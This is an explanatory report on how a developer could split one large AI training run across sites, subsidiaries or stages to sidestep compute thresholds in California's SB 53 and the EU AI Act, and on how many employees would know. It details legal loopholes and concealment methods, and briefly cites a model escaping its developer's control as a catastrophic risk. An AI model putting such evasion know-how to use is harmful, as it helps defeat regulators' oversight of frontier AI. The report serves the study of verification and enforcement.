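# How many employees would know of a split AI training run, and what protects them if they report it

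## What is a split training run, and which rules could it break?

In a split training run, a company divides the training of one large AI model between sites, legal entities or stages to make it look like several small runs and avoid rules that apply to large ones. Training a large model, such as one behind a chatbot, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its answers improve. Lawmakers in California and the European Union require developers to publish documents, assess dangers or notify an authority when training exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations.

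A company could not split a training run without staff. Engineers, data-centre technicians, accountants and executives would each know some of the facts, while regulators see little of a training run from outside. Which breaches these employees could recognise depends on what the rules count and what they require.

### Training compute and compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding account of how the Commission reads the EU AI Act, give two ways to estimate it. One starts from the model:

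$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of text comes to about 2×10^26 operations. The other starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

This multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The Commission's worked example for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes 989 trillion operations a second at peak and 50% utilisation. At that rate, the same run would take about 52,000 chips 90 days. Anyone who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, can make this estimate without seeing the model.

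A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets it at 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act sets it at 10^25, a tenth of that. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but developers can work it out before training because they have to reserve the chips. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by the start of 2027 and every year after. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under those definitions, which suggests that legislators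 were not sure they could.

### How one model can train at several sites

In conventional training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, work through different data and average their corrections after every step. That takes very fast links, which favours putting all the chips in one place. Low-communication training covers methods that let distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging data only occasionally. A leading example is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Each site takes some number of steps, H, on its own. It then works out how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange, and the system averages those movements across the M sites:

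$$\Delta = \frac{(S - \theta_1) + (S - \theta_2) + \dots + (S - \theta_M)}{M}$$

Here S is the set of parameters that all the sites shared after the last exchange, and each θ is the set that one site has reached since. The system treats the average as one large correction and applies it to the shared model, and every site continues from the result. Later versions send the model in fragments to avoid bursts of traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) adds a central program, the syncer, that merges updates from whichever sites are ready, so that a breakdown at one site does not stop the others.

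Early in 2025, Senghaas (2025) cited INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that collaborators had trained across the globe, but judged that such efforts could not yet match centralized training in scale or efficiency. In April 2026, Douillard (2026) reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that a Google team had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly supply. In a simulated comparison across eight data centres, the conventional method needed 198 gigabits per second and the new one needed 0.84. In real experiments, average benchmark accuracy was almost the same, at 64.4% for the conventional method and 64.1% for the new one.

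These runs are small compared with the thresholds. One of the paper's main experiments trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took about 3×10^22 operations by the first formula above. That is about 1/300 of the European threshold and 1/3,000 of California's. The 12-billion-parameter model would have needed about 140 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, so it almost certainly fell well short too. The paper's results for more than a million chips come from simulated hardware failures, while the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

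The results published up to April 2026 do not include a run of 10^26 operations by this method, but they suggest that one is feasible. Douillard and colleagues found that the method did better relative to conventional training as models grew, though they tested only up to 9 billion parameters. A company with its own fast fibre between campuses may not need to limit how much data it sends between them at all. It seems sensible to assume that a leading developer could carry out such a run.

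### Both laws count the model

Take a run of 2×10^26 operations that a company divides equally between four sites. Each site performs 5×10^25 operations, which is about 13,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Every site is below California's threshold. (Every site is also five times over the European one, so in Brussels the pieces would not even look small.)

Neither law counts compute by site, however. The California Legislature defined a frontier model as one "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, and the EU AI Act refers to the cumulative computation behind a model. This model took 2×10^26 operations. The company's lawyers might argue that each site trained its own copy, making four models of 5×10^25 operations each. That argument would fail in the EU, because the European Commission counts the compute behind all the weights (parameters) that a developer merges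 or averages to make a model. SB 53 has no such clause, but the argument looks weak there too, because the finished model's abilities come from training at all four sites.

The company could instead put each site in a separate subsidiary. The EU AI Act places the duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A parent company that commissions the work from four subsidiaries and markets the model as its own is therefore the provider. For a consortium, the Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider.

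California's text is looser on this point, and its duties are least certain when a run is split between legal entities. It defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. The Legislature counted a company's revenue together with its affiliates' but wrote no similar rule for compute, so a subsidiary could argue that it used only 5×10^25 operations. The parent would have a harder time making that argument, because it started the run and intended to use all of the compute, and the Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally.

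The sites could also work in succession, each taking over the model where the last one stopped. In California, the compute total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. The Commission treats everything the provider, or someone acting for it, does to a model after the large initial run starts as development of the same model. Compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data also counts. An independent company that modifies someone else's model is treated separately, and becomes a provider in its own right if it adds more than about a third of the original compute. A subsidiary acting on its parent's orders does not count as independent.

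Splitting a training run is therefore lawful, but it doesn't remove any of the company's duties, except possibly through California's treatment of subsidiaries. The company breaks the rules when it fails to send a required notice, fails to publish a required document, or makes a false statement.

### The duties at stake

Most of the duties in SB 53 apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These duties concern catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

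| Duty | Who owes it | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Whether or not the company releases the model |
| SB 53: publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | On release to third parties |
| SB 53: send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another schedule the company sets; no release needed |
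| SB 53: make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; for large ones the ban extends to statements about their framework | At any time |
| EU AI Act: notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations | The provider | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, if the model is for the EU market |
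| EU AI Act: evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | The provider | Throughout the model's life, if the model is for the EU market |

California does not require developers to declare a training run or report its compute. The transparency report covers such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A false compute figure would break the ban on misleading statements only if it misled people about catastrophic risk or the company's framework. A company that has other frontier models will already have published a framework, and its breach would be leaving this model out of it.

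The European notice must state the training compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. For the four-site run, the correct figure is 2.0×10^26. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and 5×10^25 is far outside that margin.

A model that never leaves the company triggers fewer duties. In California it needs no transparency report, and giving an outside firm access mainly to develop or test the model does not count as release. The framework and the summaries of internal risk are still required. However, the company must send a summary of "any assessment", so a company that never assessed the hidden model would have nothing to send, though it would probably be breaching its own framework.

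In Europe, the duties depend on the model reaching the EU market. The Commission also counts a model as reaching the market if the company uses it internally in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model used only for the company's own research might still be exempt. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, the notice is due early, because the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the large run begins.

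California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. European fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor, though models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can itself designate a model above the threshold that nobody reported to it, and fine the provider, but only if it learns of the model.

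### Three levels of knowledge

People who know the purpose know that the company split the run, or misreported its size, to avoid a rule. In the four-site example, they include whoever decided not to notify Brussels. People who know the layout, such as an engineer who keeps the syncer running, know that one model is training across several sites, but not necessarily why. People who see a part have some fact that would contradict a false declaration, such as a power reading from one site or an invoice for its 13,000 chips.

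How much one site's records prove depends on the law. One site's 5×10^25 operations are five times the European threshold, so a single invoice could show that a notice was due. To show that the run passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, a person would need figures from three of the four sites and some reason to think that those sites were training the same model.

An engineer who knows only that a run is split across sites has seen nothing unlawful. Google, for example, announced its own four-region run on its website. To recognise a breach, the engineer would also have to know what the company had told the authorities, and few engineers handle that correspondence. Hardware figures can also mislead, because the European Commission lets developers leave out the compute for safety testing, exploratory research and training a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train another.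 A technician who sees far more chips running than the company declared may therefore be looking at lawful work. Statutes differ on whether they protect someone who reports on such incomplete information.

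## How many people work on a large training run?

Developers of leading AI models credit hundreds of people per model, and Google has credited thousands. Most of these people never work on the training run itself. A few dozen keep it going, and a company repeating a recipe it already knows may need fewer than ten. The credits also omit some people who handle part of the run, mostly in data centres, cloud companies and back offices.

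### Published headcounts

Many developers publish a technical report with each major model and end it with a list of contributors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the names on three of these lists for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of how countries might check each other's AI projects. Team size matters to their study and to this report because large groups find it hard to keep a secret. The lists named 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini.

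The GPT-4 and Gemini contributor lists probably differ in length more because of how each company gives credit than because of the size of the runs. *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) names leads for vision, audio, tool use and product as well as text, so its list covers a whole programme of work.

Those lists date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones vary even more. The credits in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) run to 364 names. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has 3,295 authors, a figure from Ars Technica that Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers* passed on. (The initials of the first 43 authors spell out a hidden message, so the order is no guide to who did most.)

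Smaller developers list far fewer people. *K2-V2* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) names 38. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, January 2026) lists 60 contributors to a South Korean model, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 for its successor. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Upstage, another South Korean developer, names 52, a dozen of them at universities.

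| Model | Year | Core contributors | Everyone named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 85 | 287 |
| Gemini | 2023–24 | 712 | 1,254 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 222 | 529 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 85 | 364 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | – | 3,295 |
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 23 | 38 |
| A.X K1 | 2026 | 25 | 60 |
| Solar Open 2 | 2026 | 39 | 52 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | – | 43 |

Each company decides who counts as "core". The GPT-4.5 figure includes OpenAI's "foundational" contributors as well as the core contributors in research and scaling. It matches the GPT-4 figure by coincidence. None of the four smaller teams works at the frontier, so their numbers are a poor guide to how many people a record-sized run needs.

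### Who is on the lists, and who is missing

OpenAI (2023) sorted its GPT-4 credits by job, which shows how many people worked on the run itself. Only 68 of the 287 people are listed under pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, though a separate heading for work on images includes some training staff of its own. Nearly half of the 68 are listed only for work on data or the design of the model. The other 35 led the effort, built up the chip clusters, wrote the software that spreads training over many chips, checked the hardware, or did what OpenAI called "training run babysitting".

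OpenAI credited 24 people with babysitting, which means watching a run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Those 24 include all 14 people listed under distributed training infrastructure and all eight under hardware correctness, so adding up the categories would count some people two or three times.

Many others on the lists had little or nothing to do with training. The GPT-4 credits include 14 people in communications. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI listed 185 people, about half of the total, under foundational work, research and scaling. Another 127 worked on deployment and 33 on safety, and 19 were executives. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin and colleagues, 2026) credits 12 people at the developer Poolside under "Partnerships & Delivery". Some lists don't give jobs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts everyone in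 a single alphabetical list.

The lists also omit people who would matter if a company hid a run. For GPT-4, OpenAI thanked its finance, legal, operations and recruiting teams without naming most of their members. It also thanked Microsoft Azure, the cloud business that supplied the computers, for "infrastructure design and management", without naming anyone. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on Azure too, but the credits for that model have no heading for Azure staff. Baker and colleagues point out that such lists probably omit people who build and maintain data centres, suppliers' staff, and some of the developer's own product staff. Someone who reads a site's power meter or processes its invoices is therefore unlikely to appear on them.

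A company's successive training runs use largely the same people. Of the 24 people who monitored GPT-4's training run, 19 also appear in the GPT-4.5 credits two years later. At A.X, 14 of the 18 model engineers on the second model had been core contributors to the first, as had both people responsible for the second model's computing infrastructure. A company planning a hidden run would probably have to use the staff who had trained its declared models, and they would have a good idea of what a normal run looks like.

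### Five to ten people, or hundreds?

In April 2025, OpenAI published *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded conversation in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, interviewed three people who had worked on the model. They estimated that 5 to 10 people could retrain GPT-4 using what the company had since learned. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort", according to quotations in Deciphr AI's machine-generated notes on the recording, also titled *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. The estimate of 5 to 10 people was off the cuff, but the engineers' account of how they spent their time makes it believable.

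Much of that time went into working out what to do. The project began about two years before the conversation, and the team worked on it for roughly a year before training started. They did several very large "de-risking" runs, which test whether an improvement still helps as a model gets bigger. Researchers and systems engineers also spent six to nine months before the launch designing the model and its computing setup together. A team repeating GPT-4 would already know the results of this kind of work.

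OpenAI also had to build new systems for GPT-4.5, because the software that had trained GPT-4 would not have been enough. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said the company needed more compute than any one cluster could supply: "We had to go to multicluster training". In the annotated excerpts of the conversation on the web page *GPT 4.5*, he describes many separate work streams that had to come together in a short time. So by 2025 a leading company had openly trained one model on several clusters, and doing so for the first time took a lot of people. This does not establish that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 over long distances, because clusters can be on one campus or in different states.

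New equipment also fails in ways nobody has seen before. The engineers said that failure rates were high early in the run and fell considerably as they came to understand the hardware. One fault appeared only once in hundreds or thousands of steps, and would have been easy to ignore. When the team voted on the likely causes of their problems, the true one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source software they had built their own on. Fixing it cleared up several problems that had looked unrelated, and later runs won't need anyone to find it again.

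The number of people a hidden run needs therefore depends on how much experience the company has with similar runs. A developer that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations knows most of what it needs to train another of that size. If it has also trained across several clusters, the split is familiar too. A run ten times larger than anything the company has tried would probably take hundreds of people again, unless AI agents do much of the engineering.

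The 5 to 10 people would also rely on others to keep the cluster working, maintain the software and replace broken chips on site. The estimate is best read as the number of people who would run the training, and it leaves out many others who would handle some part of it.

### Teams behind low-communication runs

A company that wanted to train across distant sites might use low-communication methods, and the published examples come from small teams. The original DiLoCo paper of 2023 has nine authors. They tested models of up to 400 million parameters, a thirtieth the size of Google's four-region model from April 2026. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, has 12 authors on its technical report. Prime Intellect, the company that led the project, trained it on a trillion tokens, using about 6×10^22 operations, or 1/1,700 of California's threshold. Thirty independent providers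 contributed chips, and the 12 authors do not include everyone who kept those chips running.

These examples suggest that the method itself does not need a large team, but they are weak evidence about a run of 2×10^26 operations. Such a run would take over 3,000 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and use around 50 times as many chips as Google's real experiments. If chips fail at the same rate, it would also have around 50 times as many breakdowns a day. Somebody has to repair the hardware even if the other sites can carry on without the broken one.

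### The jobs in a multi-site run

The four-site run from the previous section, with about 13,000 chips at each site, would involve roughly the following jobs, though in a small company one person may do several of them. Tang and colleagues named eight core contributors for training and infrastructure on K2-V2, five of whom also worked on the pretraining data.

**Research leads** choose the model's size, the data and the training method, and decide when the run is ready to start. In a low-communication run, they must also choose how many steps each site takes between exchanges, which can affect how well the model learns. For GPT-4, OpenAI listed 18 core contributors to pretraining, with roles such as "execution lead" and "uptime and stability lead".

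**Pretraining engineers** turn the design into code, prepare the data and watch the run. They spend much of their day looking at loss curves, which plot the model's prediction errors as training goes on. The GPT-4.5 team said that perhaps half the time, a run looked bad and then turned out to be fine. To judge whether a split run is going well, at least some of these engineers need to see results for the whole model.

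**Distributed-systems and network engineers** write the software that divides the work between chips and combines the results. When a run uses several sites, they also run the syncer or whatever else merges the updates, and maintain the links between sites. This work grows the most when a company splits a run. OpenAI listed 14 people under distributed training infrastructure for GPT-4, and 87 under the broader heading of scaling for GPT-4.5. Anil and colleagues named four leads for infrastructure and another four for code and parallelism, each presumably with a team. Baek and colleagues credited only two people with A.X K2's computing infrastructure.

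**Cluster operators** bring new chips into service, find faulty ones and restart work after a failure. OpenAI credited ten people with scaling up the clusters for GPT-4's pretraining. Splitting a run adds to this work because each site needs someone who can reach the machines. Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people on 40-hour weeks, so four sites need about 17 people.

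**Capacity planners** decide which teams get which chips, and when. They would have to reserve the chips at all four sites for the same three months and turn away everyone else who wanted them. This can be a very small group, since OpenAI credited two people with "compute allocation support" for GPT-4, but its members see much more of where the chips go than most employees do.

**Finance staff** negotiate contracts and pay the bills. The run would use about 112 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $225 million, or $56 million per site. The company would have to record these amounts in its accounts, even if it divided them between subsidiaries. The GPT-4 credits list six people under contracting, revenue, pricing and finance support.

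**Legal and policy staff** review contracts and data licences, and prepare the documents that a company publishes or sends to regulators. OpenAI named four people under "Legal" for GPT-4 and also credited two of them for work on the pretraining data. Baek and colleagues listed three people under "Business & Compliance". These staff may know exactly what the company has declared but very little about how it is using its chips.

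**Executives** approve the budget and settle disputes over chips. OpenAI's 19 executives for GPT-4.5 include people who lead research, product and communications. Only a few of them would need to approve the plan for a particular run.

**Cloud and data-centre staff** supply the power, cooling, buildings and often the chips. If the developer owns its sites, some of these people are its employees. If it rents them, they work for a cloud company or one of its contractors. Their employer affects what they can see and which laws protect them. A cloud company's account managers and engineers may know how many chips a customer uses without knowing what model the customer is training.

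On these figures, a four-site run on a familiar recipe might need roughly 40 people: 5 to 10 to train the model, a dozen in planning, finance and legal work, a few executives and 17 technicians. For a first attempt at a new scale, a better starting point for the training team is the 185 people OpenAI credited under foundational work, research and scaling for GPT-4.5, which brings the total to well over 200. Both totals exclude the electricians, builders and suppliers who would be at the sites whatever the chips were used for.

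## How many of them would know that the run was split to avoid a rule?

Probably about nine people would know that the run was split to avoid a rule, out of roughly 50 who knew that one model was training at several sites. If the company tells people as little as it can, those numbers fall to about 5 and 18. If the run is a first attempt at a new scale and teams are as open with each other as usual, they rise to about 16 and 140. Hundreds more would see part of the evidence, such as an invoice or a power reading.

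Nobody appears to have published a direct count. These figures come from going through the jobs in the four-site example and asking what each person would have to know to do the work. Published credits support some of the figures, and the rest are assumptions.

### Who would know what

Baker and colleagues have a table that matches types of violation to the employees who would have information about them. They wrote it for agreements between states, so it covers government officials too, but most of it applies to a company. The three types of violation are false statements about declared AI work, undeclared work at a known data centre, and a secret data centre.

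The researchers and engineers who do the work and the officials who order it appear under all three. Staff who manage the chip clusters appear once the work is undeclared. Builders, maintenance crews, suppliers, and finance, procurement and legal staff appear only when the whole data centre is secret.

A split run normally involves a false statement or undeclared work at sites that everyone knows about. An electrician who knows about a large data centre outside town therefore knows nothing that a regulator doesn't. Building and supply staff are much less useful for exposing a split run than for exposing a secret data centre, although some would still see part of it. Baker and colleagues also include people who tamper with monitoring devices on chips. Neither California nor the EU requires such devices, so a split run needs nobody to tamper with them.

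For the four-site run, the jobs compare roughly as follows.

| Job | What they would see | What they would usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who approve the plan | The reason for the split and the full budget | Very little |
| Legal and policy staff | What the company told regulators, and perhaps why | How the company used its chips |
| Research leads | The model's full size, data and training compute | In some cases, what the company declared |
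| Training and systems engineers | One model, with updates arriving from four sites | What the company declared |
| Central cluster operators | Chips at all four sites working on one job | What the company declared |
| Capacity planners | About 52,000 chips reserved for the same three months | What the company declared |
| Finance staff | Four bills of about $56 million | Whether all four paid for the same model |
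| Technicians at one site | About 13,000 busy chips | What the other sites were doing |
| Cloud, supplier and building staff | Chip orders, power readings, repairs | What the customer was training |

Few people would see both how the run works and what the company declared.

### The numbers, job by job

In the low case, the company repeats a familiar training recipe and gives people only the information they need. In the high case, it is attempting a run at a new scale.

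| Job | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Legal and policy staff | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Research leads | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Know the purpose** | **5** | **9** | **16** |
| Training and systems engineers, central cluster operators | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Site technicians who learn of the other sites | 0 | 8 | 17 |
| Capacity planners and finance staff | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| **Know only the layout** | **13** | **44** | **127** |
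| **Know the layout or the purpose** | **18** | **53** | **143** |

The first three rows are assumptions. Someone has to decide to break the rule, someone has to handle the paperwork, and someone has to plan a run that fits the story. Published credits give only an upper limit on the size of these groups. OpenAI named four people under "Legal" for GPT-4, so five is about the size of a whole legal team on one model. The total could fall below five if two or three people kept the reason to themselves and gave everyone else false figures, but then the person who prepares the European notice could discover the truth by checking one spreadsheet.

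The evidence about the engineers is better. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits 33 different people with pretraining work on distributed infrastructure, cluster scaling, hardware correctness and watching the run. Excluding a few research leads, who have their own row, leaves about 30. This is the closest figure to a direct count by job, and the central case is based on it.

For the high case, GPT-4.5 is a better guide because its training ran on several clusters. OpenAI credited 22 people as foundational contributors and 87 under scaling, which makes 109, or about 100 without the research leads. Some of them may have had nothing to do with linking clusters, so 100 is probably a bit high.

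The low case relies on the estimate that 5 to 10 people could retrain GPT-4. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* (2025), Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, gave that estimate. OpenAI had already done something similar with GPT-4o, a model of similar ability that it trained by reusing much of its newer work. The low case includes five engineers besides the two research leads, and five cluster operators, because keeping one operator on duty around the clock takes just over four people.

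Google's four-region run offers a rough check. Douillard named ten leads and core contributors and thanked two people for operational support and twelve others for advice and other help. Presumably all 24 knew that one model was training in four regions. The run was tiny, which lowers the count, but the team was also inventing the method, which raises it.

The technicians' row is based on a guess about how much people talk. The four sites need about 17 technicians to cover every shift, and the three cases assume that none, about half or all of them learn that their site is one of four. The range of 3 to 10 for planners and finance staff is consistent with the eight people OpenAI credited with such work on GPT-4.

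The assumed number of engineers accounts for 90 of the 125 people by which the high total exceeds the low one, far more than any other assumption. Technicians account for 17, and all the people who know the purpose account for 11. It would therefore be most useful to find out whether the company behind a suspected run had done something similar before.

The hundreds who see a part are harder to count, because nobody publishes lists of them. They include cloud account managers, accounts clerks, maintenance contractors and power-company staff. They might also include researchers elsewhere in the company who asked for chips and didn't get them. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman described years of compute scarcity and said every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get. He called the discussions about allocation the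 company's most intense. A run of 52,000 chips for three months would be hard to keep out of those discussions, although the people who lost out might hear only that another project had priority.

### Why knowing the layout is weak evidence

Training across several sites is ordinary practice, and companies advertise it. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* (2025), Microsoft announced that it had linked new data centres in two states so that they could train models together, and that it would add more sites. It had laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fibre-optic cable for the network over the previous year. It said that spreading out the work made land and power easier to find, and that one site was no longer enough for the largest models. An engineer who asks why a run uses four sites will probably hear the same explanation, which may well be true even if the company is also avoiding a rule.

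Secrecy about the layout is ordinary too. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that Google had trained Gemini Ultra at multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each, but would not say how many sites. Competitors would like to know these details, so an instruction not to discuss them is weak evidence that the company has broken the law.

Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence is. The odds that a run is unlawful, once an engineer learns that it uses several sites, are

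$$\frac{P(\text{unlawful} \mid \text{several sites})}{P(\text{lawful} \mid \text{several sites})} = \frac{P(\text{unlawful})}{P(\text{lawful})} \times \frac{P(\text{several sites} \mid \text{unlawful})}{P(\text{several sites} \mid \text{lawful})}$$

Suppose that 1% of large runs break a rule in this way, that all of those use several sites, and that half of lawful large runs do too. Seeing that a run uses several sites should then raise the engineer's estimate of the chance of a breach from 1% to about 2%. If nearly all large runs come to use several sites, the engineer can infer almost nothing from the layout.

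The company's own declarations are much stronger evidence. An engineer who knows the number of parameters and tokens can work out the training compute in a minute. If the result is 2×10^26 FLOP and the company's notice to the European Commission gives 5×10^25, few innocent explanations remain. But engineers rarely see such notices, and in California there may be no figure to compare. The engineer could still notice that the company's published framework ignores a model it ought to cover, but that requires judgement about a long document rather than a simple calculation.

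People who know the layout may also work out the purpose. Those who had worked on the company's declared models might wonder why this one had no safety evaluation or why the lawyers kept asking about chip counts. The central estimate of nine counts only people who know because of their job, so it could be too low by the end of a three-month run.

### What would turn them into witnesses

If the company had to publish each model's training compute, or at least show the number to its staff, far more people could recognise a false figure. In the central case, up to 53 people could do so instead of about nine.

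Something similar happened at OpenAI, which in 2023 promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured to date, to be used over four years. The team worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that allocation and got far less through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Without the public 20% figure to compare with what they saw, they would have known only that the team was short of chips.

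The comparison with a split run is imperfect, because the shortage held back the Superalignment team's own work and gave people close to it a grievance. Engineers on a hidden run would have all the chips they needed. One of Fortune's sources also said there had never been clear metrics, and a vague declaration is hard for anyone to contradict.

For a split run, the declaration would have to name the sites as well as the total. Suppose the company declared four separate models of 5×10^25 operations each. A technician who saw 13,000 chips running for 90 days would find that this matched the declaration. Only someone who knew that the four "models" were one could object. If the declaration listed every site and each model's training dates, engineers, planners and central operators could check it against their own work.

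Companies would resist publishing all of this, but staff could check it in private. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep a secure office near the company and that relevant employees visit it regularly. Each employee uses a computer there to read the declarations about their own work, while representatives of the company and the inspectors supervise without seeing the screen. All visits last the same time, so the company can't tell who reported something. Employees only need to notice that a number is wrong, even if they suspected nothing beforehand.

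This arrangement would be elaborate for a company that only has to obey California law. Baker and colleagues had in mind states that might watch their own citizens and block their messages. They also admit that sending everyone from the largest suppliers, some of which have around 100,000 employees, would be impractical. A simpler version would let named engineers read the company's notice and confirm the figure, which would take them about an hour.

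An even cheaper measure would be to require signed statements from employees. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes that AI developers periodically submit statements signed by several independent employees, for example five or more from different divisions. These statements would confirm that the developer was not doing research banned by an international agreement, but similar ones could cover training compute. In the central case, the people who know why the run was split work in management, legal affairs and research. If employees in systems engineering and capacity planning also had to sign, the company would have to tell more people the secret or ask them to sign something they could see was false. They might also sign without checking, as people often do, so they would need access to the records.

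### Sites, subsidiaries or stages

The estimate so far assumes that the company splits the run between sites. This kind of split involves the most engineers, because they have to connect the sites, merge their updates and deal with failures at each one. A large share of these engineers must know the layout to do their jobs. The lawyers and accountants may notice nothing unusual, especially if the company rents chips in several places anyway.

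Splitting a run between legal entities mostly involves office staff. Each subsidiary needs directors, accounts and contracts that set out who pays for the chips and who owns the model. Lawyers and finance staff would probably ask why one project needed four subsidiaries, so the number who know the purpose would be towards the top of the range, perhaps 10 to 16. Outside lawyers and auditors could add a few more. The engineers would do the same work as before and might not know which subsidiary was paying for which site. California's treatment of subsidiaries is uncertain, so some of the lawyers might know the purpose and still sincerely believe that the arrangement was legal.

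Splitting a run between stages requires the fewest people to see the whole run. Microsoft describes AI training as a series of stages that now includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and the generation of synthetic data. Different people often handle these stages. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* credits 12 people with the flagship training runs for reinforcement learning and alignment, and only three of them were among the 24 who had watched the pretraining run. The later team would know that it had started from an existing model, because it had to load one, but it might not know how much compute had been used to train that model.

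If a run is split into stages, the important witnesses are the research leads, the capacity planners and anyone who keeps a running total of the compute behind each model. That could be fewer than a dozen people, even if well over a hundred worked on the model at some point. A company could also combine these methods. A run divided between four sites and four subsidiaries would involve both the engineers needed for the sites and the lawyers and accountants needed for the subsidiaries.

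### Secrecy inside the company

AI companies already restrict what their employees know, mainly to protect trade secrets. The Decoder, drawing on a Financial Times report from July 2025, described a practice at OpenAI called "information tenting", in which employees can work only on projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. A company with such rules wouldn't need new ones for a split run, and employees wouldn't find the existing ones suspicious.

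Secrecy of this kind would lower the count most among people at the edge of the project. Technicians would be less likely to hear about other sites, and finance staff might see only a project code. It would have much less effect on the engineers at the centre, some of whom have to see results for the whole model. The low case already assumes strict rules, and it still includes 18 people who know the layout or the purpose.

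Secrecy also slows the work. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* (2025) noted that tenting had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. That could hurt a difficult run. Few of the GPT-4.5 team guessed the cause of their worst bug, and a smaller team might have taken longer to find it. A company trying something new would have to tell more people or risk a worse model, while a company repeating a familiar run would lose less by keeping the secret.

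Baker and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness in any system that depends on employees. A determined violator could use a small group of carefully chosen people and watch them closely, and every one of them might be willing to lie. However, a formal clearance system needs a list of who has clearance, and an investigator who obtained that list would know whom to interview.

### What happens when AI does the engineering

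The credits for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 date from 2023 and 2025, and later runs may need fewer engineers. Scher reports that leading AI companies are trying to automate their engineers' and researchers' work, though people remain important to it. He expects the balance to shift substantially toward automation within several years.

It is hard to say how far automation would reduce the number of people who know the layout. An engineer who used to write code may now direct and review the agents that write it, but still knows what the code is for. If anything, someone supervising agents across a whole system would see more of the layout than someone who wrote a single component. So automation might reduce the number of engineers while raising the share who understand the run.

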